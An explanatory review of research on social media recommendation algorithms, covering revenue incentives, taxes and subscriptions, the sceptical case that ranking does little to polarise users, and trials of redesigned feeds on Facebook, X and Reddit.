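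A crude change to a recommendation algorithm can cost a platform revenue. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment on an Indian platform that replaced some users' personalised posts with random ones for a month. Those users spent 35 per cent less time on the platform. They would normally have seen 19 toxic posts in a month, and they saw 2.5 fewer for every rupee of advertising revenue that the platform lost. The random posts were not matched to users' tastes at all, so most of the lost time probably had little to do with toxicity. The change also increased the number of toxic posts shown to users who had previously seen the fewest, from 10 to about 13.

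Advertisers may restrain platforms only weakly, even though few brands want to appear beside abuse. Moehring, who studied Reddit's politics community, notes that managers have to balance engagement against these concerns. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that many advertisers objected to Twitter's direction after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. The price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, but rose to $2.23 in 2024. These prices don't show how many ads the company sold, so its revenue may not have recovered with them.

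According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 per cent, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44 to 38 per cent. These users also see the most advertisements, so a platform has a financial reason to give their preferences extra weight.

A platform that reduces toxic content on its own may also lose users' time to its rivals. In the toxic-content experiment, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related websites that the extension did not alter, mainly other social media. The researchers suggest that platforms may have too little reason to curb toxicity, because some of the resulting engagement goes to other sites. This is one of the better arguments for a rule that applies to every platform at once.

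### Today's clicks and next year's users

All these comparisons cover a few weeks or months. A company that expects to exist for decades should care more about retention, meaning whether people keep using the service. A feed that increases daily use can reduce retention. For example, a provocative feed might hold people for 30 minutes a day but lose 5 per cent of its users each month, while a calmer feed holds them for 27 minutes and loses 3 per cent.

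| Time since launch | Provocative feed: minutes a day per original user | Calmer feed: minutes a day per original user |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| 3 months | 25.7 | 24.6 |
| 6 months | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| 12 months | 16.2 | 18.7 |

The calmer feed overtakes the provocative one in daily use after about five months, and its total use catches up after about a year. A manager who ran a six-week test would choose the provocative feed and lose money in the long run. A longer test would be enough to correct this, without a law or tax.

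Whether real platforms are in this position is uncertain. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that retention can improve when a ranking takes into account users' answers to questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the experts were describing their own companies' experience and were discussing survey answers in general, not ways to reduce political hostility.

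### Taxes and subscriptions

A tax on advertising revenue would make engagement less profitable, but it might not change which feed is the most profitable. If a provocative feed earns $100 from advertising and a calmer one earns $92, a 10 per cent tax leaves $90 and $82.80. The provocative feed would remain more profitable at any tax rate below 100 per cent.

The tax could make a difference if the platform had another source of income that favoured the calmer feed. Suppose subscriptions add $10 to the provocative feed and $16 to the calmer one. Without a tax, the provocative feed earns $110 and the calmer one $108. With a 25 per cent tax on advertising, each earns $85, and at higher rates the calmer feed is more profitable. A modest tax might therefore achieve nothing. Maryland introduced a tax on digital advertising in 2022, at rates of 2.5 to 10 per cent depending on a company's size, but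 it was meant to raise money for schools, and a platform's recommendations do not affect its bill.

Platforms have also tried subscriptions. Meta has sold ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in the European Union since 2023, in response to privacy law, but the offer did not include a different way of ranking posts. A service funded entirely by subscriptions would have less reason to maximise the time people spend on it. It would still benefit from habitual use, because someone who rarely opens an app is likely to cancel.

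Some evidence suggests that people would pay more for recommendations they approve of on reflection. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues trained software to predict which news articles people actually wanted to read and which they would ideally want to read. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 participants. Their main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions differed.

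| Outcome | Article people actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (7-point scale) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again (7-point scale) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People in the second group also said they would pay 19 per cent more per month for the service. A company that measured only clicks would reject the recommendations that people valued more. But participants saw only one article and did not have to pay anything, and the difference in their willingness to return was small. The results give a news service reason to try a subscription product designed this way, but they are too limited to predict whether it would survive.

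### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could also keep its advertisements but rank posts by a different measure. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile towards political opponents than those selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm.

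The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Such a feed could be more pleasant but also a stronger echo chamber. The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so few civil posts from opponents may have been available. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

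Ranking by values carries a similar risk. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that reorders X feeds by values the user chooses, and reports that people could tell the reordered feed from their usual one. Epstein told 404 Media that such tools could create "value echo chambers". In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers also suggest promoting posts that express values shared across political divides, which would partly return to the logic of bridging.

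Many platforms already use survey answers and buttons such as "Show less" in their rankings, but Milli and colleagues report that engagement still dominates. One reason is that people click constantly but rarely answer surveys, so the software has much less survey data to learn from. The other is that time on the platform brings in advertising revenue. ProMarket suggests that regulators could monitor what recommenders optimise and measure how well it matches users' long-term welfare. This would be less intrusive than dictating a ranking, and would make it harder for companies to present engagement as proof that people are satisfied.

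## The case that ranking is not the main cause

Sceptics reject the assumption behind the remedies described so far, that ranking does much to divide people. They think people mostly choose like-minded sources for themselves, ordinary feeds already contain a good deal from the other side, and hostility between political camps has older and larger causes than social media. If they are right, even the fairest ranking anyone has proposed could leave a platform's users about as divided as before.

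A sceptic can accept that ranking changes what people see. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), which announced results from a joint project by Meta and outside academics, describes algorithms as extremely influential in people's experience of the platforms. The disagreement is over whether changing the feed also changes what people believe or how they feel about their opponents.

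### What feeds contain

The most complete measurements come from Facebook. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used the company's data on all its active adult users in the United States in the summer of 2020. Facebook's software gave each user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and each page or group received the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative.

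The median user got 50.4 per cent of their posts from like-minded sources, 14.7 per cent from the other side, and the rest from sources near the middle. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, and slightly more than one in five got less than a quarter. Politics made up only about 7 per cent of a typical feed.

Most feeds favoured the user's political side but still included the other. But Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the country, so even a fifth of them is more than 46 million people. The method also classified posts by who shared them, so a fishing photograph shared by a conservative counted as conservative content.

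The figures for X are harder to interpret. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, describe the feeds of a control group around the 2024 American election. Political content made up 17.7 per cent of these feeds. Democrats got 63.9 per cent of their political content from the other side, while Republicans got 64.5 per cent of theirs from their own side.

Taken at face value, the figures show that Democrats and Republicans saw nearly the same mix of political content, with about 64 per cent of it leaning Republican. In sealed echo chambers, each side would see mostly its own content. The figures instead suggest that the platform's political content leaned right for everyone.

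An earlier study found something much closer to separate echo chambers, at least for Democrats. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used software to label the political leaning of individual posts in the summer of 2023.

| Share of political content that leaned right | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, chronological feed | 5.4% | 52.4% (with independents) |
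| 2023, algorithmic feed | 9.3% | 54.2% (with independents) |
| 2024, control group | 63.9% | 64.5% |

The two studies' methods differ too much for the table to show a trend, even though X changed between them and its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Jaidka and colleagues could score only 17 per cent of the account appearances in their data, and these came from 2,061 prominent accounts out of more than 359,000. They also scored accounts that a post merely mentioned, so a Democrat's attack on Trump could have counted as Republican content. The 64 per cent figure is evidence against sealed echo chambers, but it is too uncertain to be conclusive.

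The 2023 figures also support the sceptics. Democrats saw few conservative posts in either feed, but they saw more in the algorithmic feed. The accounts they had chosen to follow produced a more one-sided feed than X's recommender did.

Some research on YouTube also suggests that ranking is not the main cause. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of one study, as saying that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. However, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users towards extreme material.

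### What people bring with them

If people build their own echo chambers, their behaviour should counteract changes to the ranking. Nyhan and colleagues found that it did somewhat. When they reduced the number of like-minded posts in users' feeds, users became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained. Users also saw more posts from the other side, but were less likely to react to each one.

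Liu and colleagues measured choice more directly by letting people pick videos from a short list. Liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had picked at random. This mild preference suggests that most people would watch a fair amount from the other side if it were offered, which may encourage supporters of exposure constraints.

The preference is stronger among the small audience for extreme material. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that viewers of extremist YouTube channels tend to subscribe to them already, and that many views of political videos come from links on other websites. A fairer recommender would have little effect on people who arrive through subscriptions or outside links.

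Polarisation also has causes outside social media. Americans' hostility towards the opposing party was growing well before Facebook opened in 2004, so ranking can't have started the trend, although it may have accelerated it. Nyhan and colleagues point out that most people get only a small part of their information from social media, and also get it from television and conversations with friends. They add that persuasion is always difficult, and perhaps more so during a heated election.

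*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment that removed political ads from people's feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. It found no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout. Campaigns design these ads to persuade, so if they have so little effect on these outcomes, it would be surprising if changing the order of posts had a large one.

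### Two experiments during the 2020 election

The project with Meta also tested ranking. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject the academics' designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor the findings. Two of the experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, with volunteers using their normal accounts.

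In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw 15 per cent more political content, 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources and more content from moderate friends, but less uncivil content. After three months, the chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

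Nyhan and colleagues ran the other experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users. For about half of them, the researchers ranked all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups as low as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

| | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
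| Posts seen per day | 267 | 255 |

Surveys after the election measured eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims, and none changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, for votes and views of the candidates, was 0.056 towards more partisan answers. The researchers also found no significant effect in any of 272 tests on subgroups, such as people with strong views or those who started with the most one-sided feeds.

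This is much stronger evidence than a null result from a few hundred volunteers. The trial had about 11,700 people per group, and the researchers had surveyed everyone beforehand, so they could adjust for existing differences. This allowed them to reliably detect a change in affective polarisation of 0.019 standard deviations, or about half a point on a thermometer whose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points.

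But the trial was a weaker test of exposure to opposing arguments than it may appear. Facebook filled most of the gap with posts from politically neutral sources, because participants had few friends and pages from the other side. By the averages above, participants saw about 71 posts a day from the other side instead of 55. If 7 per cent of the extra posts were political, as in a typical feed, they saw roughly one more political post a day. The experiment shows that seeing a third less from one's own side does little over three months. It did not test an exposure constraint that adds political posts from outside a person's network.

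*Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia's (2023) commentary for *Nature*, concluded that the project exposed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation. A third experiment supports that conclusion, since reducing the number of reshared posts did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

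### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

The study compared the chronological feed with a ranking that Meta changed while the study was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original article did not report these changes. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent from 3 November.

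Guess and colleagues reported 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues attribute a considerable portion of that gap to emergency changes to the algorithm, and argue that readers could wrongly conclude that the ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for about half of the algorithmic feed's advantage. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 59. Suppose the changes had cut the algorithmic figure by 24 per cent throughout the trial, without affecting the chronological feed. The ordinary algorithm would then have shown 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78 items, which is 22 per cent fewer than the chronological feed rather than 41 per cent fewer. The real correction could be smaller, since the drop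 began with about 50 of the trial's 90 days left. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so their figures can't be combined exactly.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is a fair defence of the experiment's logic, but it doesn't answer the complaint about disclosure, since readers couldn't know the system had changed partway through.

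The dispute matters less for the results on attitudes. If Meta had temporarily made its ranking milder, the comparison with a chronological feed would understate any harm from the usual ranking. The experiment on like-minded sources is less vulnerable because both its groups used the algorithmic feed, so the emergency changes would have reached both. More generally, Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms in advance, as researchers do with their study plans, so a company could improve its ranking while it knows it is being studied.

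### A slanted feed and a balanced one

Liu and colleagues built their own video platform so that they would not have to depend on an existing one. It looked like YouTube and used videos and recommendations from the real site. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. The slanted version offered three videos that agreed with the one just watched and one that opposed it, while the balanced version offered two of each.

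The researchers recruited 8,883 people across the four experiments, and sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and the share of conservative videos that conservatives chose by 12. In some groups it also changed viewing time by 5 to 7 minutes.

Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only two significant effects came from the same experiment on the minimum wage, in which the slanted version moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Affective polarisation did not change consistently in any group. The fourth experiment showed people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, to imitate the "rabbit hole" that critics of YouTube describe, and this affected opinions no more than videos of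 constant extremity did.

The same trial can be read as a test of a remedy. The balanced version gave each side half the recommendations, a stricter guarantee than most supporters of exposure constraints propose, and it left people with almost the same opinions and feelings as the slanted version. However, a single session can't show what either version would do over a year, and the researchers couldn't rule out effects on a small, susceptible group.

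Ludwig and colleagues, whose trials in Germany and the United States appear above, found that recommendations matched to people's politics pushed moderates further apart on migration. Their result and the two small shifts on the minimum wage suggest that a slanted feed can move opinions on some issues. The slanted feed did not make people consistently more hostile to the other side in either study.

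### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching a feed algorithm on as well as off, whereas the Meta experiment on chronological feeds only switched one off. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers asked 4,965 American users which feed they normally used, then paid them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks.

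Of these users, 1,206 had started with the chronological feed and 3,759 with the algorithmic one. Within each group, the researchers compared people who had to switch feeds with people who kept the same one. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
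| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these effects, even though that comparison involved three times as many people and could have detected a smaller effect.

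Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. Some users followed conservative activists they discovered this way, and those accounts stayed in their feeds whether the algorithm was on or off. In a chronological feed after the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had never used it.

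This could mislead a researcher. Suppose someone follows 20 accounts that each post once a day, and two of them belong to conservative activists. Activists then supply 10 per cent of the chronological feed. The algorithm raises this to 20 per cent by adding posts from strangers, and the user follows three of the new activists. When a researcher later switches the algorithm off, activists write 5 of the 23 posts in the chronological feed, or 22 per cent. The researcher sees almost no change and concludes that the algorithm made no difference, although it had doubled the activists' share.

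This weakens one of the sceptics' inferences. People in the Meta experiment had used algorithmic feeds before it began, so any accounts they had followed because of those feeds would have stayed in their chronological feeds. It also complicates the idea that people choose their own echo chambers, since the algorithm had influenced some of their choices.

Another possible explanation is that users who chose the chronological feed already differed from the others. Only 24 per cent of users had chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but these users might also have differed in ways the survey missed, such as how readily they change their minds.

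Even so, the experiment supports the sceptics on hostility, because opinions changed but affective polarisation did not. Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. If so, the two parties ended up slightly further apart on some issues without liking each other any less. The sample was too small to test this difference between parties reliably.

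### Simulations that divide without ranking

Some researchers have looked for the cause by building artificial platforms and removing the recommender. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 users, each played by a language model with a biography based on a real respondent to an American election survey. At each step, a user could post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. In the basic version, five of the ten posts in each feed came from accounts the user followed, and the other five were popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

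The users soon clustered by party. About 92 per cent of ties were within the same group, giving an average E–I index (ties across groups minus ties within them, divided by all ties) of −0.84. Attention was also very unequal, with 10 per cent of posts receiving 90 per cent of the reposts.

Larooij and Törnberg's model showed users popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking, so their claim that these patterns arose without a recommendation algorithm is not quite right. Their chronological version is better evidence, since it replaced those posts with the newest ones. It made attention far more equal, cutting the most popular user's following from about 203 to 56, but the clustering remained and the link between extreme views and popularity grew stronger.

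Showing users more posts from the other party, the nearest equivalent to an exposure constraint, had little effect because users kept engaging with their own side. Favouring empathetic and well-reasoned posts reduced clustering the most, but still left about 87 per cent of ties within groups.

The proposed explanation is that reposting shapes who follows whom. People repost what provokes them, and some of their followers discover the original author and follow that author too. Over time, partisan reactions determine who is visible, however the feed is ranked. If so, a fairer ranking would address only a symptom of how people share.

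Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, use a simpler simulation without language models. Each of 500 users has an opinion between −1 and 1 and ignores any post more than 0.45 away from it. For example, a user at 0.2 who sees posts at 0.1, 0.5 and −0.6 ignores the post at −0.6 and moves slightly towards 0.3, the average of the other two. Sometimes the user also unfollows the author of the ignored post and follows someone with a closer opinion.

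These two habits can split the population into camps even when the recommendations are random. The recommender mainly affects the order of events. In some runs, opinions move apart before people sort themselves into separate networks, and in others the networks separate first. When people change their minds and their contacts at similar rates, recommending posts by similarity of opinion makes it more likely that the networks separate first. People then cut their ties earlier, and the resulting camps are more tightly knit.

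Sceptics can point out that division can arise without personalised ranking in both models. But the second model also shows that ranking can worsen an existing division, and that a platform might need to act before opinion surveys show a problem. On the route where networks separate first, the model often ended in polarisation with reposting and nearly always in consensus without it.

Simulations of this kind can prove that a set of assumptions is enough to produce division, but not that real people behave as assumed. The risk that they don't is obvious with language models, because a model prompted to act as a Republican may produce a stereotype of one. Larooij and Törnberg got similar results from two other language models, but all three could reproduce the same stereotypes. Their simulation recorded whom users followed and what they reposted, but did not measure affective polarisation.

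Researchers are beginning to check simulations against real people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), researchers showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users and tried three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Moving news up the feed worked best. Results for a treatment that added news to the feed were in the same direction as those of a comparable study with human participants. This supports using simulated users to choose which designs to test on people, but it is weaker evidence about hostility, which the researchers did not try to reproduce.

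### What short trials leave open

Critics of the sceptical case reply that three months is a short time. Whether this matters depends on how long small effects last. Suppose ranking increases affective polarisation by 0.01 standard deviations every three months, too little for even the Facebook trial to detect reliably. If these increases never faded, the total after ten years would be 0.40, a large change. If half of the accumulated effect faded every three months, the total would never exceed 0.02.

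Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. In the X experiment, people kept following the accounts they had found, which is one reason to expect some persistence. But Nyhan and colleagues note that the effects of information on opinion are often temporary. They also accept that their trial could not capture the effects of years of earlier use.

Volunteers' friends also still see the old feed, argue about what it shows them and share it. If ranking divides people by changing public conversation as a whole, a trial would miss most of the effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their study also left out changes in what creators make, because it kept the supply of videos largely fixed.

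Experiments in which people leave a platform avoid part of this problem, because participants also lose the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. This suggests that social media contributes to division, but it doesn't show that ranking is responsible, because participants also stopped seeing their friends' posts, reading the comments and spending time there.

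The sceptics' evidence is therefore strongest against the claim that ordinary ranking quickly makes people hate their opponents. It is weaker on slow effects, and it reveals little about feeds designed to reduce hostility. A chronological feed is not designed to do that. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have pulled people's feelings in opposite directions. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's own algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation, but they cite another experiment on X in which moving posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the feed did have an effect.

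## Whether redesigned feeds reduce polarisation

The Meta and X experiments in the previous section mostly compared feeds that the platforms already offered. Other researchers have built new feeds and tested whether they make people less hostile. Some of these feeds did, but typically by only one or two points on a 100-point feeling thermometer. The more successful designs added news or moved hostile posts down. A design that favoured posts acceptable to both parties had no detectable effect.

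### Two early trials of opposing views

Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and other prominent figures on the opposing political side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, by 0.11 to 0.59 standard deviations depending on how closely they followed its posts. Democrats who followed the conservative account moved slightly to the left, but not by a statistically significant amount. Researchers use the term "backfire effect" for a move away from the views shown, which is one of the risks of exposure constraints noted earlier.

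For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Ro'ee Levy (2021) invited Facebook users to follow up to four news outlets, either liberal or conservative, and gave a control group no invitation. About two months later, people who had received the other side's news were slightly less hostile to the other party, though their political opinions had not detectably changed. Stray and colleagues put the reduction in hostility at 0.03 standard deviations, or just under one point on the feeling thermometer.

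These results don't contradict each other. Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy, while Levy's reduction was in hostility.

The trials also used different sources. Bail's participants saw posts from prominent partisans, many of whom make a living by attacking the other side, while Levy's saw ordinary news coverage. Bail's team paid people to follow the account, but Levy's participants could decline outlets they disliked, so those most likely to resent the other side's news may never have seen it. An exposure constraint might produce results closer to Bail's if it filled its quota with politicians' posts, and closer to Levy's if it used news reports.

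Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even when they followed both. A guaranteed minimum of opposing posts could show these users more from outlets they had already chosen to follow.

### Five new algorithms on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge compared five designs at once. Stray and colleagues chose three through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. Their final sample was 9,386 American adults, who installed a Chrome extension. When someone opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned an altered list. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so slower loading could not explain any difference between the groups.

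Three of the algorithms appeared earlier. Two use Jigsaw's classifiers to reorder posts by tone; one promotes civil posts, and the other also demotes hostile ones. The third, Diverse Approval, is the version based on imaginary Republicans and Democrats.

Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradicted common assumptions about each party. Examples in its instructions included a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans, and Texas producing more solar energy than California. Add News inserted posts that matched topics in the person's feed and came from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings. These posts could make up at most 15 per cent of what the person saw in a day.

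The trial ran for about six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but participants answered the last survey in January, after roughly three to four months of using the new feeds. The two tone-based algorithms started on 6 September and the other three in early October, with a further delay on Facebook.

The main measure of affective polarisation combined the thermometer gap with a similar gap in how comfortable people felt having friends from each party. Across all five algorithms, this index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap alone shrank by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. The effect was similar for Democrats and everyone else.

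Participants rated the other party slightly more warmly and their own slightly less warmly, by about the same amount, though neither change was significant by itself. Perhaps half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from people liking their own party less, which is not what most people mean by better relations between parties.

Stray and colleagues say the gap in the United States has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so their effect would reverse two and a half years of growth. They did not test whether the effect would last after people returned to their usual feeds, so this comparison makes it sound more durable than anyone has shown it to be. They also cite a review in which other attempts to reduce hostility, mostly one-off exercises, produced an average change of 5.4 points. They argue that their smaller effect still matters because a platform could apply a new ranking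 to everyone and leave it running.

The researchers found no significant effect on most of the other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other side, support for political violence and beliefs about the other side's support for it. Add News did not improve people's knowledge of current events, even though its designers built it largely for that purpose. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the researchers had registered this as a secondary outcome.

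### How reliable is the 1.5-point reduction?

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the polarisation index runs from a reduction of about 0.004 standard deviations to one of about 0.05, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The 1.5-point change on the thermometer is not, by itself, statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The researchers had also registered ten primary outcomes. If none of them had really changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, but the p-value for polarisation was about 0.02. That correction is arguably too strict for the trial's main purpose, but a sceptic could reasonably ask for a replication.

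All five algorithms had estimates in the hoped-for direction, but the researchers compared each one with the same control group. If that group happened to become a little more hostile for unrelated reasons, all five algorithms would appear to work.

Many people dropped out. Of the 16,823 who installed the extension and completed the first survey, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. About half of the 9,386 completed at least one follow-up survey. That proportion was similar in every group, which makes the comparison fairer, but the people who stayed may be unusual. The researchers had to approach more than 250,000 people to find their participants, 62 per cent of whom leaned Democratic.

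The effect may also depend on whether people use X. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before treatment, the reduction fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The smaller sample made an effect harder to detect, and the two estimates are close enough that chance could explain the difference. Even so, there is little evidence yet that these algorithms reduce polarisation among people who use only Facebook or Reddit.

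In other ways, the trial probably understated what a platform could achieve. It changed feeds only in a desktop browser, so participants still saw the usual ranking on their phones, where most social media use happens. Stray and colleagues also expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because friends' feeds and creators' incentives would change too.

Google's Jigsaw unit helped to fund the trial, including the two algorithms that used its classifiers, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. One of those algorithms produced one of the two significant reductions, and Add News, which did not use Jigsaw's classifiers, produced the other. The researchers declared no competing interests. They registered the outcomes before treatment began, which limited their freedom to choose flattering results.

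### What each algorithm achieved and what it cost

The trial also measured how long people spent on each platform and how they felt about their experience there. The experience index combined four questions about the previous two weeks: whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something they considered bad for the world. In the table, † marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

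| Algorithm | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Civil posts up, hostile posts down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Civil posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
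| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |

The differences in the first column are too uncertain to rank the algorithms. For example, the difference between the two tone-based algorithms was not significant. About 1,300 to 1,450 people used each algorithm, so a comparison with the control group could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations or more. The three algorithms without a significant reduction may still have produced a small one.

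Diverse Approval, a form of bridging-based ranking, had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation and cut time on X by about 17 per cent. A version that used real approval from both sides, rather than approval predicted by a language model, might do better.

Across all five algorithms, the experience index fell by 0.038 standard deviations. This result would remain statistically significant after the strict correction for ten tests, so the evidence that the new feeds made people's experience slightly worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced hostility. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted. Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts from people's feeds, possibly including some they valued.

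The algorithm that promoted civil posts and demoted hostile ones had the best overall results. Its effect on polarisation was almost as large as that of Add News, with no significant decline in users' experience. Its users spent 7 per cent less time on Facebook but 16 per cent more on X, where participants averaged only about three minutes a day on their computers.

Stray and colleagues report that their algorithms as a whole reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. But these figures are almost identical to the ones they give for the two tone-based algorithms alone, probably because their method compared people who had the same start date, and the start date they assigned to the control group matched only those two algorithms. A simple average of the five rows in the table gives smaller reductions of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12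 on Reddit, and a smaller increase of 0.13 on X.

The trial therefore supports the claim that a less hostile feed doesn't always reduce the time users spend on a platform. It doesn't show that such feeds generally increase use of X, since one of the five reduced it substantially.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the effect of hostility more directly. Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, changed only the position or number of posts expressing hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, not the mix of viewpoints.

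A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile, and these made up about 11 per cent of participants' feeds before the experiment.

The 1,256 participants used X through a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. Their feeds were not altered for the first three days. Over the next seven, one experiment moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, while a parallel experiment added more hostile posts to other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

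| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |
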